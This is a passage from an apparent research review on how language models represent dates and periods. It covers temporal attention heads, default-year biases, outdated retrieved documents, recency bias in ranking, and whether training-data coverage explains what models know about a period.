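These experiments included only questions that a model already answered correctly, so they can't show why RedPajama-7B names Real Madrid for every year. The signal from the year might be missing, or present but too weak to overcome a strong association. Repeating the patching experiment on wrong answers could help distinguish these explanations.

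### Parts of the network that respond to dates

Each layer has several attention heads, which draw on preceding words in different ways. In an earlier paper, *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that matter for dated facts, such as who was president of South Korea in 2004, but not for undated ones, such as the colour inside a fruit. They found two of these "temporal heads" in Llama 2 7B, one in Qwen 1.5 7B and one in Phi-3-mini.

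Switching off these attention heads lowered the average score on dated facts, measured as a probability, from 29.7% to 25.6% in Llama 2, from 22.4% to 19.8% in Qwen 1.5 and from 35.4% to 26.0% in Phi-3-mini. Scores on undated facts changed by less than one point. The heads are thus fairly specific to time, but the models kept most of their performance on dated facts without them, so the year must also have an effect elsewhere. In Llama 2, wrong presidents became especially probable around the years when a new president took office, which resembles a temporal shift.

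The heads also responded, though more weakly, to "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so they detect more than four-digit numbers. In one example, Park and colleagues took a head's activity from sentences in which the model was confident about a year and added it while the model processed a sentence it had previously gotten wrong. The model's answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was Russia's president on the date in question.

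Govindan and colleagues examined the feed-forward layers in three smaller models. They used transcoders, which are substitute networks that break a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features responded to any year, and others to a specific year. A third group linked a period to its events and people. One such feature in Gemma 2 2B responded to language about the coronavirus pandemic.

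The researchers then reversed the activity of 31 features that respond to any year. On questions about 2020 that Gemma 2 2B had answered with high confidence, its F1 score fell from 0.91 to 0.38. Reversing 31 random features lowered it only to 0.74. Reversing the year features also shifted the model's answers away from those it gave for the named year and towards those it gave when the question said "recently". In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this left results on arithmetic and common-sense questions intact. In Qwen3-4B it affected them considerably, so the features there may do more than represent time.

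Making a model use a year was much harder than stopping it from using one. The researchers amplified about 40 features for a particular year while asking the model what had happened "recently". For 2020, this raised the F1 score from 0.07 to 0.18, whereas writing the year in the question gave 0.35. For 2024, the score rose only from 0.08 to 0.09. The word "recently" in the question may have pulled the model towards a different time.

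### Putting the date first

The position of the date matters because the model's representation of a word can depend only on that word and earlier ones. The year can affect the representation of Brady's name in "In 2020, Tom Brady played for", but not in "Tom Brady played for which team in 2020?", where it comes after the name. The rewritten TempLAMA questions in the 2024 study had the second form, which may have contributed to the high rates of time invariance. However, a year at the end of a question can still affect the answer. When Govindan and colleagues moved the year there, suppressing their temporal features still weakened the model's preference for the answer that fitted the year.

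Niwa and colleagues tested only sentences that begin with the year, because moving the year elsewhere in an English sentence would also have changed the grammar or made the sentence unusual. But Wallat and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that putting the date first helps because it can affect how the model processes the words that follow.

They also found that adding an absolute date to the front of an undated question raised scores by about 55% in relative terms, which would turn a score of 20% into 31%. If a user knows when something happened, "In 1995, who lost the WBA boxing title?" is therefore a better question than one that leaves the date out or says "about 30 years ago". Guessing the year is riskier, because in the 2024 experiments a year that was wrong by more than a few years lowered scores below those for questions with no date.

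## Which period do models favour when the question names no year?

When the right answer to an undated question has changed over the years, the models tested so far often give one that was already out of date at their training cutoff. This is partly because they lack newer facts, but they also hold some newer facts that they don't use by default. Adding a recent year to the prompt or giving the models a little extra training gets them to use these facts. When the prompt includes documents, models often follow those instead of their memory, and a newer date seems to give a document a modest advantage.

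### Llama 2 and the answers of 2019

Testing which period a model favours requires questions that name no year and whose correct answer has changed over time. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built such a test, TAQA, from Wikipedia tables that list facts by date. They used GPT-4 to generate questions from the tables, such as "Which team won the UEFA Europa League?" Each of the 20,148 questions has at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, and the average is 15.6. The researchers checked 200 by hand and judged 92.5% correct.

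The model replies once to each question, and a program compares the reply with the right answer for every year from 2000 to 2023. The reply's F1 score against one year's answer is the target-year F1. The year with the highest average target-year F1 is the model's default year. This design makes years easier to compare, because every year's score comes from the same questions and replies.

A second measure gives partial credit for answers from other years. For a target year j, it is the highest value, over all years i, of

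F1 against year i × 0.8^|i − j|

Eintracht Frankfurt won the Europa League in 2022, and Chelsea won it in 2019. If the target year is 2022 and the model replies "Chelsea", the target-year F1 is 0, but the discounted score is 0.8³ = 0.51. The formula discounts later years the same way as earlier ones, which can inflate the score. For example, "Sevilla" scores 0.8 because the club won in 2023, even if the model's reply was based only on the club's 2020 win, which alone would score 0.64. A third measure, the best F1 for any year with no discount, shows whether the reply was ever right.

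Llama 2 70B, a base model from 2023, gave answers that best matched those for 2019, although its training data ran to September 2022. It scored 17.2 out of 100 against the answers for 2022 and 19.8 against those for 2021, a year its data covered in full. It scored 55.9 when an answer could match any year, so most of its answers that were right for some year were wrong for 2022.

A low score for 2022 might just mean that the model had never learned that year's facts. To test this, Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt. One included the year ("As of year 2022, the answer is"), and the other gave five sample questions with their 2022 answers. They also fine-tuned the model, training it further on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers and no mention of a year. They chose questions that the model already had some chance of answering correctly.

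| Llama 2 70B | F1 for 2022 | Discounted F1 for 2022 | Best F1 for any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint of the year | 17.2 | 34.1 | 55.9 |
| Prompt names 2022 | 24.4 | 37.9 | 52.8 |
| Prompt has five examples from 2022 | 27.6 | 40.2 | 53.6 |
| Prompt has both | 27.4 | 40.3 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 40.7 | 55.4 |

Fine-tuning raised the score for 2022 by 62%. Prompting with five examples worked almost as well, and it is better evidence that the newer facts were already in the model. A prompt changes no parameters, and five examples can't supply the answers to 9,000 test questions. The model apparently inferred the intended year from the examples alone, since naming 2022 as well made no difference.

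The last column of the table shows that fine-tuning left the best score for any year almost unchanged, so the model mainly switched from older correct answers to newer ones. Learning the test format alone doesn't explain this shift, because fine-tuning on TAQA questions with answers from random years didn't move the model towards the present, and fine-tuning on an older question set, Natural Questions, moved it towards 2017. The researchers also argue that fine-tuning on questions the model could already answer worked better than other selections, but on the 13-billion-parameter version this gained only 0.7 points over using all the data.

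The models also contained older facts. Fine-tuning on the answers for 2010 multiplied the score for that year by up to 2.8. A test with undated questions could therefore make 2010 look like a blind spot when a model contains many facts about that year but answers for a later one.

When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 separately for each of several years, its answers still matched 2019 best, and they matched 2010 and 2015 better than 2022. The fine-tuning should have removed most of its preference for other years, so the model probably also knew less about 2022, the last year before its cutoff.

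Ordinary instruction training didn't help. Tülu 2 70B, an instruction-trained version of Llama 2, scored 16.2 for 2022, slightly less than the base model.

### How often is the newer fact stored but unused?

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looking at one change at a time. They took 8,746 cases from Wikidata in which one person succeeded another between 2010 and 2024, for example as head of government, chief executive or head coach. They asked four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters who holds the position, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two names.

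On these questions, the models favoured the older name in 53% to 54% of cases, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. The figure also includes people about whom a model has almost no information, and in those cases its preference for one name means little.

Hossain and colleagues therefore kept only the cases in which a model gave the newer name a reasonably high probability when the question included a suitable date ("As of 2022, who was..."). This left 28% of the cases for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 66% for Llama 3.1 8B. They then counted how often a model favoured the older name without a date and the newer name with one, which was 4% of the time for the smallest model and 10% for Llama 3.1 8B. Putting a date at the start of the question recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. This high rate is unsurprising because the researchers had selected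 cases in which the model responded to a date.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the conflicts make up about 7% of all 8,746 cases, or roughly one in eight of those in which it preferred the older name. In the rest, adding a date either left the newer name too improbable or did not reverse the preference. So knowledge that a date can bring out explains only a minority of the model's outdated preferences in this test.

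On TAQA, by contrast, the right prompt raised Llama 2's score for 2022 by more than half. That model has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, so it may have stored more of the newer facts for the prompt to bring out. The smallest of Hossain and colleagues' four models also had the fewest conflicts, but the models differ in training data and cutoff too. The tasks are also different, since a TAQA question has many former answers that can compete with the latest one, while Hossain and colleagues compared only two names.

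### Does a model know what year it is?

A model that assumes the wrong current date might give facts from the wrong year. Van Adrichem and colleagues used three methods to measure the date that models assume, and got conflicting results.

The first test, based on verb tense, defines a model's present as the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" is more probable than "was" or "were" after a phrase like "In 1960 there". By this measure, base models are nearly up to date. Across 13 of them, this year was on average 0.85 years away from the training cutoff. Four models matched the cutoff year, eight were one or two years early, and one was a year late.

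Asking a base model for the year directly gives a much less precise result. OLMo2-1B's answers varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 years. After instruction training, the model consistently answered 2023, which the researchers traced to the dates in the instruction data. When they shifted those dates forward by 200 years, the model's answer became 2223, but its verb tenses still placed the present at 2022.

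The third test asks for the most recent instance of something that recurs, such as the last host of the Winter Olympics or the latest winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. Answering "PyeongChang" for the Winter Olympics implies that the current year is between 2018 and 2021. The test covered 18 such facts, each worded three ways, and the researchers graded every reply by hand. The base versions of OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B gave the answer that was current in 2023, their cutoff year, for only 4% of prompts. They gave an answer that had been correct earlier for 81% and an invented one for 15%.

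The instruction-trained versions refused 54% of the prompts and invented an answer for 5%. The paper also reports "25% current" in a sentence about the replies in which the models did answer, but the figure is very probably a share of all prompts. Two models with 54 prompts each make 108 replies, of which 58 were refusals and 50 were answers. No whole number out of 50 comes to 25%, but 27 out of 108 is exactly 25%. If so, the models would have been current in 27 of their 50 answers, or 54%, and out of date in 18.

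On that reading, instruction training did more than make the models cautious, because refusing can remove outdated answers but can't raise the number of current ones from 4 to 27. The base models may already have contained some of the current facts, as with Llama 2, or the instruction data may have supplied them. Part of the difference could also come from the prompts, since the base models completed a sentence while the instruction-trained models answered a question.

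OLMo 2's verb tenses fit 2023 or 2024, but its facts are often years older. The prompt "In 2023 there" includes a year, so the model only needs to have learned which verbs usually follow. Completing "The most recent Winter Olympics was held in" requires picking the newest host from all those that were once described in articles as the most recent, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes it from the others.

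The same difference helps explain why putting the date in the prompt has such uneven effects. The figures of 94.6% for the stated year and 1.7% for the tense come from a version of OLMo2-1B that the researchers had trained with a current year in its instructions. They tested it with every current year from 1900 to 2250. To state the year, the model only has to repeat a number from the prompt. To choose the right tense after "In 2040 there" when told that it is 2058, it would have to compare the two years, but it seems to rely instead on the verbs that followed such years in training. Whatever year the prompt gave, the model's tenses never placed the present outside 2019 to 2030. Experiments on the model's internal workings also suggest that the two tasks use separate mechanisms. The choice of tense depends on the representation of the year in the sentence, but the researchers found no consistent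 pathway for answering the direct question.

Some larger models do better. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both repeated the stated year every time, but the 27B model used tenses that matched it for 53.3% of the years, compared with only 1.1% for the 9B model.

Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test whether stating a date also updates the facts a model gives. The TAQA results suggest that it can in part, because naming 2022 directly before the answer raised Llama 2's score for that year from 17.2 to 24.4.

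### Recognising that an answer may have changed

An assistant with web search doesn't have to rely on its default year, but it first has to recognise that the answer may have changed. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) tests this with RecencyQA, a set of 4,031 questions. Each has one of twelve labels for how soon its answer is likely to change, from "within an hour" to "not expected to change". The best of six open models, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right label for 52% of the questions and came within one step for 79%. Some of its errors may be faults in the labels, which another language model assigned. In a sample checked by people, 76% of the labels matched the majority's choice.

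For some questions, the right label depends on the situation. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, can change within hours during the Games but stays the same for years between them. When RecencyQA described two such situations for the same question, Gemma labelled each correctly in 45% to 47% of cases but got both right in only 14.8%. If the two results were independent, it would get both right in about 21%, so the model probably tends to keep its first label when the situation changes. RecencyQA doesn't measure which period a model prefers, but it suggests that a model could easily answer from memory when it should search.

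### One document from the wrong time

A document in the prompt can override what the model remembers, even when the document is about the wrong time. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) asked about office-holders, company heads and athletes' teams on a given date, and added one paragraph about a different time. For example, a question about the US president in July 2007 came with a paragraph on Donald Trump's election in November 2024. In the reverse case, the question was about the end of 2024 and the paragraph described an earlier office-holder. The table shows the percentage of exact matches.

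| Model | Past date, no document | Past date, newer document | End of 2024, no document | End of 2024, older document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 57.3 | 70.5 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 61.2 | 68.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.5 | 26.6 | 54.7 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4 | 10.8 | 53.1 | 42.1 |
| Phi-4 | 47.8 | 10.0 | 51.0 | 42.7 |

In relative terms, these five models' scores fell by an average of 47.66% (25 percentage points) when the document was too new and 18.17% when it was too old. Phi-4 gave the newer document's answer to 78% of the questions about the past, and GPT-4o did so for 15%. Dates in the document helped the models detect the mismatch, and removing them raised GPT-4o's share to 40%.

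Zhu and colleagues conclude that models recognise outdated text more easily than text from the "future". That would be consistent with models favouring newer documents, but they were never given two documents to choose between. The newer paragraph always named the current office-holder, whom the model might have named even without the paragraph. The older paragraph may also have mentioned when the person left office, which would make it easy to dismiss.

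Outdated documents misled models much more often in a test on professional advice. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform rules where the official answer had been reversed. For each question a model answered correctly without help, they then showed it a genuine but superseded document. This overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the models were instructed to trust the document. GPT-5.5 dropped 74 of 83 correct medical answers. A preference for new information can't explain these errors, because the models replaced a newer fact from memory with an older one from the document.

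In a further test with 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues left the old document unchanged and varied only the date on which the model had to apply it. The date alone made little difference. But when the prompt also gave the date when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. People who supply documents to a model should therefore state when a rule ended as well as when it was written.

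### Choosing between older and newer documents

Search systems sometimes use a language model to rank results, and these rankings give a more direct test of preference. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, rank 100 passages by relevance to a query. They then added invented publication dates, from 1926 for the top passage, 1927 for the next, and so on to 2025 for the last, and had the models rank them again. In the second ranking, the average publication year of the top ten was between 0.8 years (Qwen2.5-72B) and 4.8 years (Llama 3 8B) later. Completely reversing the list would have raised it by 90 years, so relevance still mattered far more than the date.

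The experiment probably overstates the effect. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling that brought in another passage made the top ten newer on average, even if the model ignored the dates. Fang and colleagues don't report a second ranking without dates, which would show how much the order changes regardless. However, the passages in places 11 to 20 also became newer for every model, which random changes would explain less easily.

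In a second experiment, the models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the passage each model had chosen 1980 and the other one 2025. The choice flipped in 9% of pairs for Qwen2.5-72B and 25% for Llama 3 8B. Again, the researchers did not test the dates the other way round, so the changed wording may have caused some of these flips.

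There is thus some evidence that models favour older facts when answering from memory and newer documents when the prompt supplies them. Qwen2.5-7B, which was tested both ways, showed both preferences in a mild form. It slightly preferred the previous office-holder from memory and switched to the newer-dated passage in 12% of pairs. A model can have both preferences because they have different sources. Memory reflects how often each answer appeared in training, whereas a date in the prompt is a visible clue, and on many topics a newer page is more useful. A preference for newer pages would partly make up for outdated memory on questions about the present, but it could do harm on questions about the past, as in the German law test, where web search may have favoured the current version of the law.

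However, models do not simply favour the newest date. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of the same Wikipedia page, each labelled with the time of its edit. In one example, the August 2024 version lists the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the July 2025 version lists him with the Boston Bruins. The question asks for his team on 16 July 2025, so the model should use the newer version. Each version also had a collection date, the day it was supposedly downloaded, which has no bearing on the answer.

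The researchers gave one version a collection date of 16 July, the day in the question, and the other 17 July, then swapped the dates. When the older version had the matching date, the share of correct answers fell by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open models. For Qwen2.5-72B it dropped from 77.1% to 28.3%. A large loss remained when the alternative date was 15 July, so a preference for the earlier download can't fully explain the result. Telling the models to ignore the collection dates helped little. Swaps between dates far from the one in the question had much smaller effects.

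A date that matches the question can therefore outweigh clear evidence about which version is newer. Reasoning before answering reduced the loss for Qwen3.5-35B from 30.1 to 11.1 points, though results varied for other reasoning models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects on the Wikipedia pages. They also rarely switched to the older answer on invented records, where the open models lost over 90 points.

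## Does the amount of training text about a period explain how well models know it?

The amount of training text explains some of what models know, but no study seems to have shown that it explains the differences between years. Models recall a fact more often when more training passages support it, and an experiment that removed such passages suggests that this link is causal. It is harder to extend this link from single facts to whole periods, because models score well on some periods that people have written little about and badly on some that people have written a great deal about.

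### What the coverage explanation predicts

According to the coverage explanation, the more training passages support a fact, the likelier a model is to recall it. If n is the number of supporting passages and r(n) is the chance of recall, r rises as n rises. Accuracy for a year y is then an average over the questions about that year:

A(y) = average of r(n) over all questions about y

If the amount of training text explains how well models know a period, models should score lower on years whose tested facts have fewer supporting passages. The year should make no difference among facts with the same number of passages. For example, a model that correctly answers 40% of the questions about 1990 that have about 100 supporting passages each should also correctly answer about 40% of such questions about 2015. Any gap between the two years would need another explanation.

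Both predictions concern how many passages cover each tested fact, and a period with more text overall can have fewer passages per fact. In a hypothetical example, a million passages about 2008 cover 100,000 facts, with ten passages each, while 50,000 passages about 1808 cover only 500 facts, with 100 passages each. A model should do better on the 1808 facts, even though it was trained on 20 times as many passages about 2008.

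For questions about a particular date, the count must be even stricter and include only passages that state or imply the time, since only these can help a model tell the years apart. A passage that mentions Ronaldo and Real Madrid without indicating when he played there makes "Real Madrid" a more likely answer for every year, including those he spent at other clubs. Passages that do indicate the time may be unevenly spread across the years, even for a single fact. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* suggests that texts link a president to the first and last years of a term more often than to the years in between, but this is a hypothesis that is not based on a count.

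### How training text is spread over time

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied large parts of the web since 2007. Each archived page has a collection date as well as a creation time and a focus time. Pages are easiest to count by collection date, but that count is the least useful for estimating what a model could learn about a period.

Crawl dates show when web pages were collected, not when they were written or which period they describe. A page collected in 2017 could be a 2005 article about 1945. This limitation applies even to *TiC-LM* (2025), which divides 2.9 trillion tokens of web text into 114 crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. Collection methods also affect how much text each crawl contributes. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that three widely used collections, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, all start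 with crawls from 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025. In 2017 the number of distinct websites doubled in one of them and tripled in the other two. Common Crawl had just added pages within two links of the million most popular sites, so the jump reflects a change in collection and not necessarily a change in the web. *RedPajama* (2024) reports that its second dataset has far fewer documents from the crawls of 2014 to 2016, up to ten times fewer for German. Its developers also removed duplicates from the newest crawl backwards, so a page that stayed online for years counts only towards the latest crawl that contains it.

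Creation times go back much further because some collections include old books. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) contains books that are out of copyright in the United States, which as of 2024 meant those published before 1929. More than 130,000 of them come from the Library of Congress. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the supply of historical English text for training peaks in the century before 1931, because later books are harder to use legally.

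Focus time matters most for the coverage explanation and is the hardest to measure. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year from 1900 to 2100 appears in the phrase "In [year]" in the training data of OLMo 2. The most common year was 2008 in the first stage of training, which uses a large general web collection, and 2010 in the second, which uses a smaller, more carefully chosen one. The data runs to 2023, so both peaks come more than a decade before it ends.

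Writers mention recent years most. In *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books*, Michel, Shen and colleagues (2011) found that mentions of "1880" had fallen to half their peak by 1912, after 32 years, while mentions of "1973" took only ten years to halve. In *Studying How the Past is Remembered* (2011), Au Yeung and Jatowt found that news articles also refer to the recent past much more than to earlier times.

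But a training collection adds up texts from many years, and a year collects mentions for as long as people keep writing about it. Suppose a collection has equal amounts of text written in each year from 2004 to 2023, and that mentions of any year halve every ten years. The total for a year y is the sum, over every writing year c that is not earlier than y, of

0.5^((c − y) / 10)

This gives 1.0 for 2023, 7.5 for 2014, 11.2 for 2004 and 5.6 for 1994. The most-mentioned year is 2004, the first year in which people were writing, because it was mentioned when it was recent and then for 19 more years. If the amount of text grew over time, as it has on the web, the peak would move later, so a peak at 2008 or 2010 is about what one would expect from a collection that ends in 2023.

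However, counting mentions of a year misses most of the relevant text. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) used copies of Wikipedia from different years and kept pages that were new or had changed. Fewer than 2.5% of these pages mentioned the year their copy was made. A page can describe a new minister or law without naming the year. Counting may also include pages that mention a year, such as 2008, but are about something else.

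Some indirect evidence about remote periods also comes from *The Other Mind* (2025), which examined three embedding models. These models turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they represented years in the distant past as very similar to each other. They did the same with years far in the future, and the paper attributes this to a lack of distinct, documented events. That explanation could apply to the distant past too, but it is a guess about the training data, which the researchers didn't count.

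### Recall rises with the number of supporting passages

The classic evidence comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They used a program to identify the people, places and things in each document of several large training collections. For each quiz question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, a large open model from 2022, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

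If the rise between these points is steady, each tenfold increase in documents adds about ten percentage points, and halving the number costs

10 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 3 points

This is a rough figure from one old model, but it suggests that a large gap in accuracy between periods requires a very large difference in coverage. If the number of documents supporting each fact halved with each earlier decade, accuracy would fall by only about three points per decade. For a ten-point gap, one period would need ten times as many documents per fact as the other.

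Rare facts might be harder, which would produce the same curve. Kandpal and colleagues checked this in two ways. People who answered the questions with the relevant text in front of them did best on those with the fewest documents, so these questions weren't harder in general. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many documents and hardly changed on those that had few. The second model trained on about 30% less text, but the researchers compared only the questions whose documents they had removed.

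The counts are noisy. In a sample of 300 documents that the program had marked as relevant, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it. Counting documents that mention just the subject or just the answer was worse, and these counts did not predict accuracy for questions with fewer than five documents that mention both. A count of how often "2008" appears in a collection also tracks only one term, so it may predict little about rarely mentioned facts from that year.

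The number of relevant documents for each question was strongly correlated across five text collections, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. If this also holds for dated facts, models from different developers should be weak on many of the same periods, even if the developers gathered their training text separately.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* found the same pattern using monthly page views instead of document counts. The correlation between a subject's page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for text-davinci-003, the largest model in the 2024 study of temporal blind spots, but only about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. On the 4,000 least popular of 14,000 questions, text-davinci-003 scored 19%, barely more than the 16% of a model with 20 billion parameters. For these older models, larger size mostly helped with popular subjects. If the same applies to periods,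 a larger model would improve least on the periods with the least coverage.

Newer studies use models whose training data is public, which makes counts of relevant text more reliable. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 small models on Wikipedia and recorded which passages mention each of more than seven million entities, including indirect mentions such as "the team" or "he". The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than page views or the number of passages that mention only one of the two.

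Even with these better counts, frequency left much unexplained. During training, a one-billion-parameter model forgot 5.2% of the facts covered by more than 1,000 passages and learned 8% of those covered by only one to ten. The wording of the passages seemed to matter too. Among the most frequent facts, those the model got right had more passages that named both the subject and the answer outright. The researchers didn't change the wording of any passages to test whether this was the cause.

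Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, also tested the effect of names by asking each question twice, once with the subject's usual name and once with another, such as "Jack Back" for the musician David Guetta. Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, correctly gave Guetta's occupation as DJ but gave Jack Back's as actor. In all ten models for which the researchers could count how often a subject appeared in the training data, accuracy rose with that frequency. But once they controlled for how often the exact name appeared, the correlation between subject frequency and accuracy was only 0.06 to 0.15. This probably understates the effect of coverage, because they counted only mentions of the subject. The result still suggests a problem for older periods, whose texts may use names that a modern question does not.

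How often a name appears in training also does not predict everything a model does with it. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in 100 documents with invented ones and asked OLMo-3-7B-Think questions about the text. The resulting drop in accuracy was not clearly related to how often the real names appeared in training (correlation −0.10, 95% interval −0.25 to 0.03). But the model was given the documents, so this tested reading rather than recall.

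None of these studies seems to report its results by year, and many of their questions are undated and concern facts that stay the same, such as birthplaces, occupations or the director of a film. The studies therefore support the first half of the coverage explanation, that more passages make recall more likely, but they do not test whether the year still matters when facts appear in the same number of passages.

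Researchers could test this by taking dated questions for each year, counting the passages in OLMo 2's training data that mention the subject, the answer and the right time, and comparing years among questions with similar counts. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) describes a simple way to start, by counting the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, allowing for different forms of their names. Researchers would also need to count passages that support a wrong answer.

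### Models that learn only from old text

Researchers can change the coverage instead of counting passages. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computation, so any difference between the two should come from the training text.

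Underwood and colleagues included both models in Chronologic, a test of how well models represent the English-speaking world of 1831 to 1930. It has 866 questions based on 187 texts from the period, including diaries, textbooks, novels and trial records. Depending on the question, the model has to fill in a missing sentence or phrase (a cloze task), write a passage that a particular kind of author might have written, or provide a fact or draw a conclusion. In the likelihood version, the researchers compare the probability the model gives to the genuine answer with those it gives to answers that are wrong or sound too modern, so the model doesn't write anything.

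The table shows how often the genuine answer came out as the most probable.

| Model | Missing text | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, text before 1931 | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Talkie's modern twin, web text | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned on period text | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |

In every category, Talkie led all seven models, including Qwen 2.5 72B, which has more than five times as many parameters and scored 38.0% on knowledge and inference. Tuning on period text also raised Qwen 2.5 7B from last place to third in the overall ranking, which accounts for how confident a model is in each answer.

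This is weaker support for the coverage explanation than it first appears, because scores on the test depend on both a model's knowledge of the period and the probability it assigns to the period's prose. Underwood and colleagues note that models trained mainly on modern text can do worse than random guessing on the first two kinds of question, because the answers are long enough for style to decide the result. In those cases a modern model assigns higher probability to the modern-sounding wrong answer, so its score is a poor measure of what it knows about the nineteenth century.

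The tuned Qwen model evidently learned how people wrote without learning more of the facts that the test asks about. Its extra training used 119 books from 1875 to 1924, none of them in the test. Its score on missing text more than quadrupled, but its score on knowledge and inference went from 37.0% to 34.4%, a change small enough to be chance. A better overall score on the test is therefore not evidence of better knowledge. This result doesn't count against the coverage explanation, since 119 books would contain few of the tested facts.

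Tuning had the same effect on a commercial model. After OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was tuned on 340 examples from period books, its score for matching the style of the requested date rose from 65.8 to 98.9 out of 100, but its knowledge score fell from 68.9 to 62.7.

The best evidence for an effect on knowledge is therefore Talkie's 9.9-point lead over its twin in the last column. On that group's 234 questions, chance could produce a gap of up to about nine points between two equally good models, or somewhat less because both answered the same questions. Style may also contribute to the lead. One question, from an 1895 textbook, is about the force needed to move part of a lathe. The genuine answer is "13.36 lbs", and one of the wrong ones is "13.4 lbf", nearly the same number in more modern notation, so a model could choose correctly from the notation without doing any mechanics.

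For 62 of the 234 questions, the right answer is "insufficient information", because nobody could have known the answer at the time. One, written from the point of view of a 1924 radio handbook, asks about the advantages of an antenna that did not exist until the 1940s. Talkie may do well on such questions because its training text contains almost nothing about anything after 1930, so doing well on them doesn't show that it knows more about 1924.

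Style alone can produce gaps of this size, without any difference in knowledge. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) had another model rewrite everyday questions about cooking, fishing and family life in the prose of the 1800s. Each question required picking the most sensible continuation, and none required historical facts. After the rewriting, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 54.0% for the modern Qwen3-4B and rose from 36.2% to 40.0% for TypewriterLM, which the researchers trained on text from 1700 to 1913. Talkie's score hardly changed.

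### Text from a period and text about it

When models write their own answers to the Chronologic questions, the ranking changes completely. Talkie's instruction-trained version scored 22.6 out of 100 for knowledge, compared with 50.2 for Qwen 2.5 72B, 96.1 for GPT-6 Astra and 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The commercial models are probably much larger and they reason before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training text. But it shows that a model can know a great deal about the period without learning mainly from old text.

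Models trained only on old text also miss most major events from before their cutoffs. Luo and colleagues collected events since 1700 from Wikipedia's timelines and asked models to explain each one and give its year. They kept the 1,744 events that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered correctly, 81% of those they tried. Of the events before each model's cutoff, Talkie got 34.5% right and TypewriterLM 6.2%, even though all their training text was supposed to come from before the cutoff.

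Some of this reflects how well the model answers questions rather than what it knows. Talkie scored only 2.9% on the same events before instruction training, and that training is unlikely to have taught it most of the additional facts it got right afterward. Poor scans are another cause. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts as from human ones. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Counts of training text include passages even if every third word is garbled, so they can greatly overstate the useful coverage of periods whose texts survive mainly on paper.

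The difference between creation time and focus time probably matters as well. Wikipedia's timelines list what later generations consider important, described in later terms. A newspaper of 1859 may report a publication or a skirmish in a few lines, with no sign that it will belong in a timeline. Most passages that connect such an event with its name, year and significance may have been written in later decades. If so, adding histories written afterwards would improve a model's knowledge of what we now ask about a period more efficiently than adding text written at the time.

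Levine and colleagues found that Talkie did worse than its modern twin on standard tests of knowledge, and that removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap. They suspect that scanning errors and differences in subject matter explain the rest.

### Good scores with little text, and bad scores with plenty

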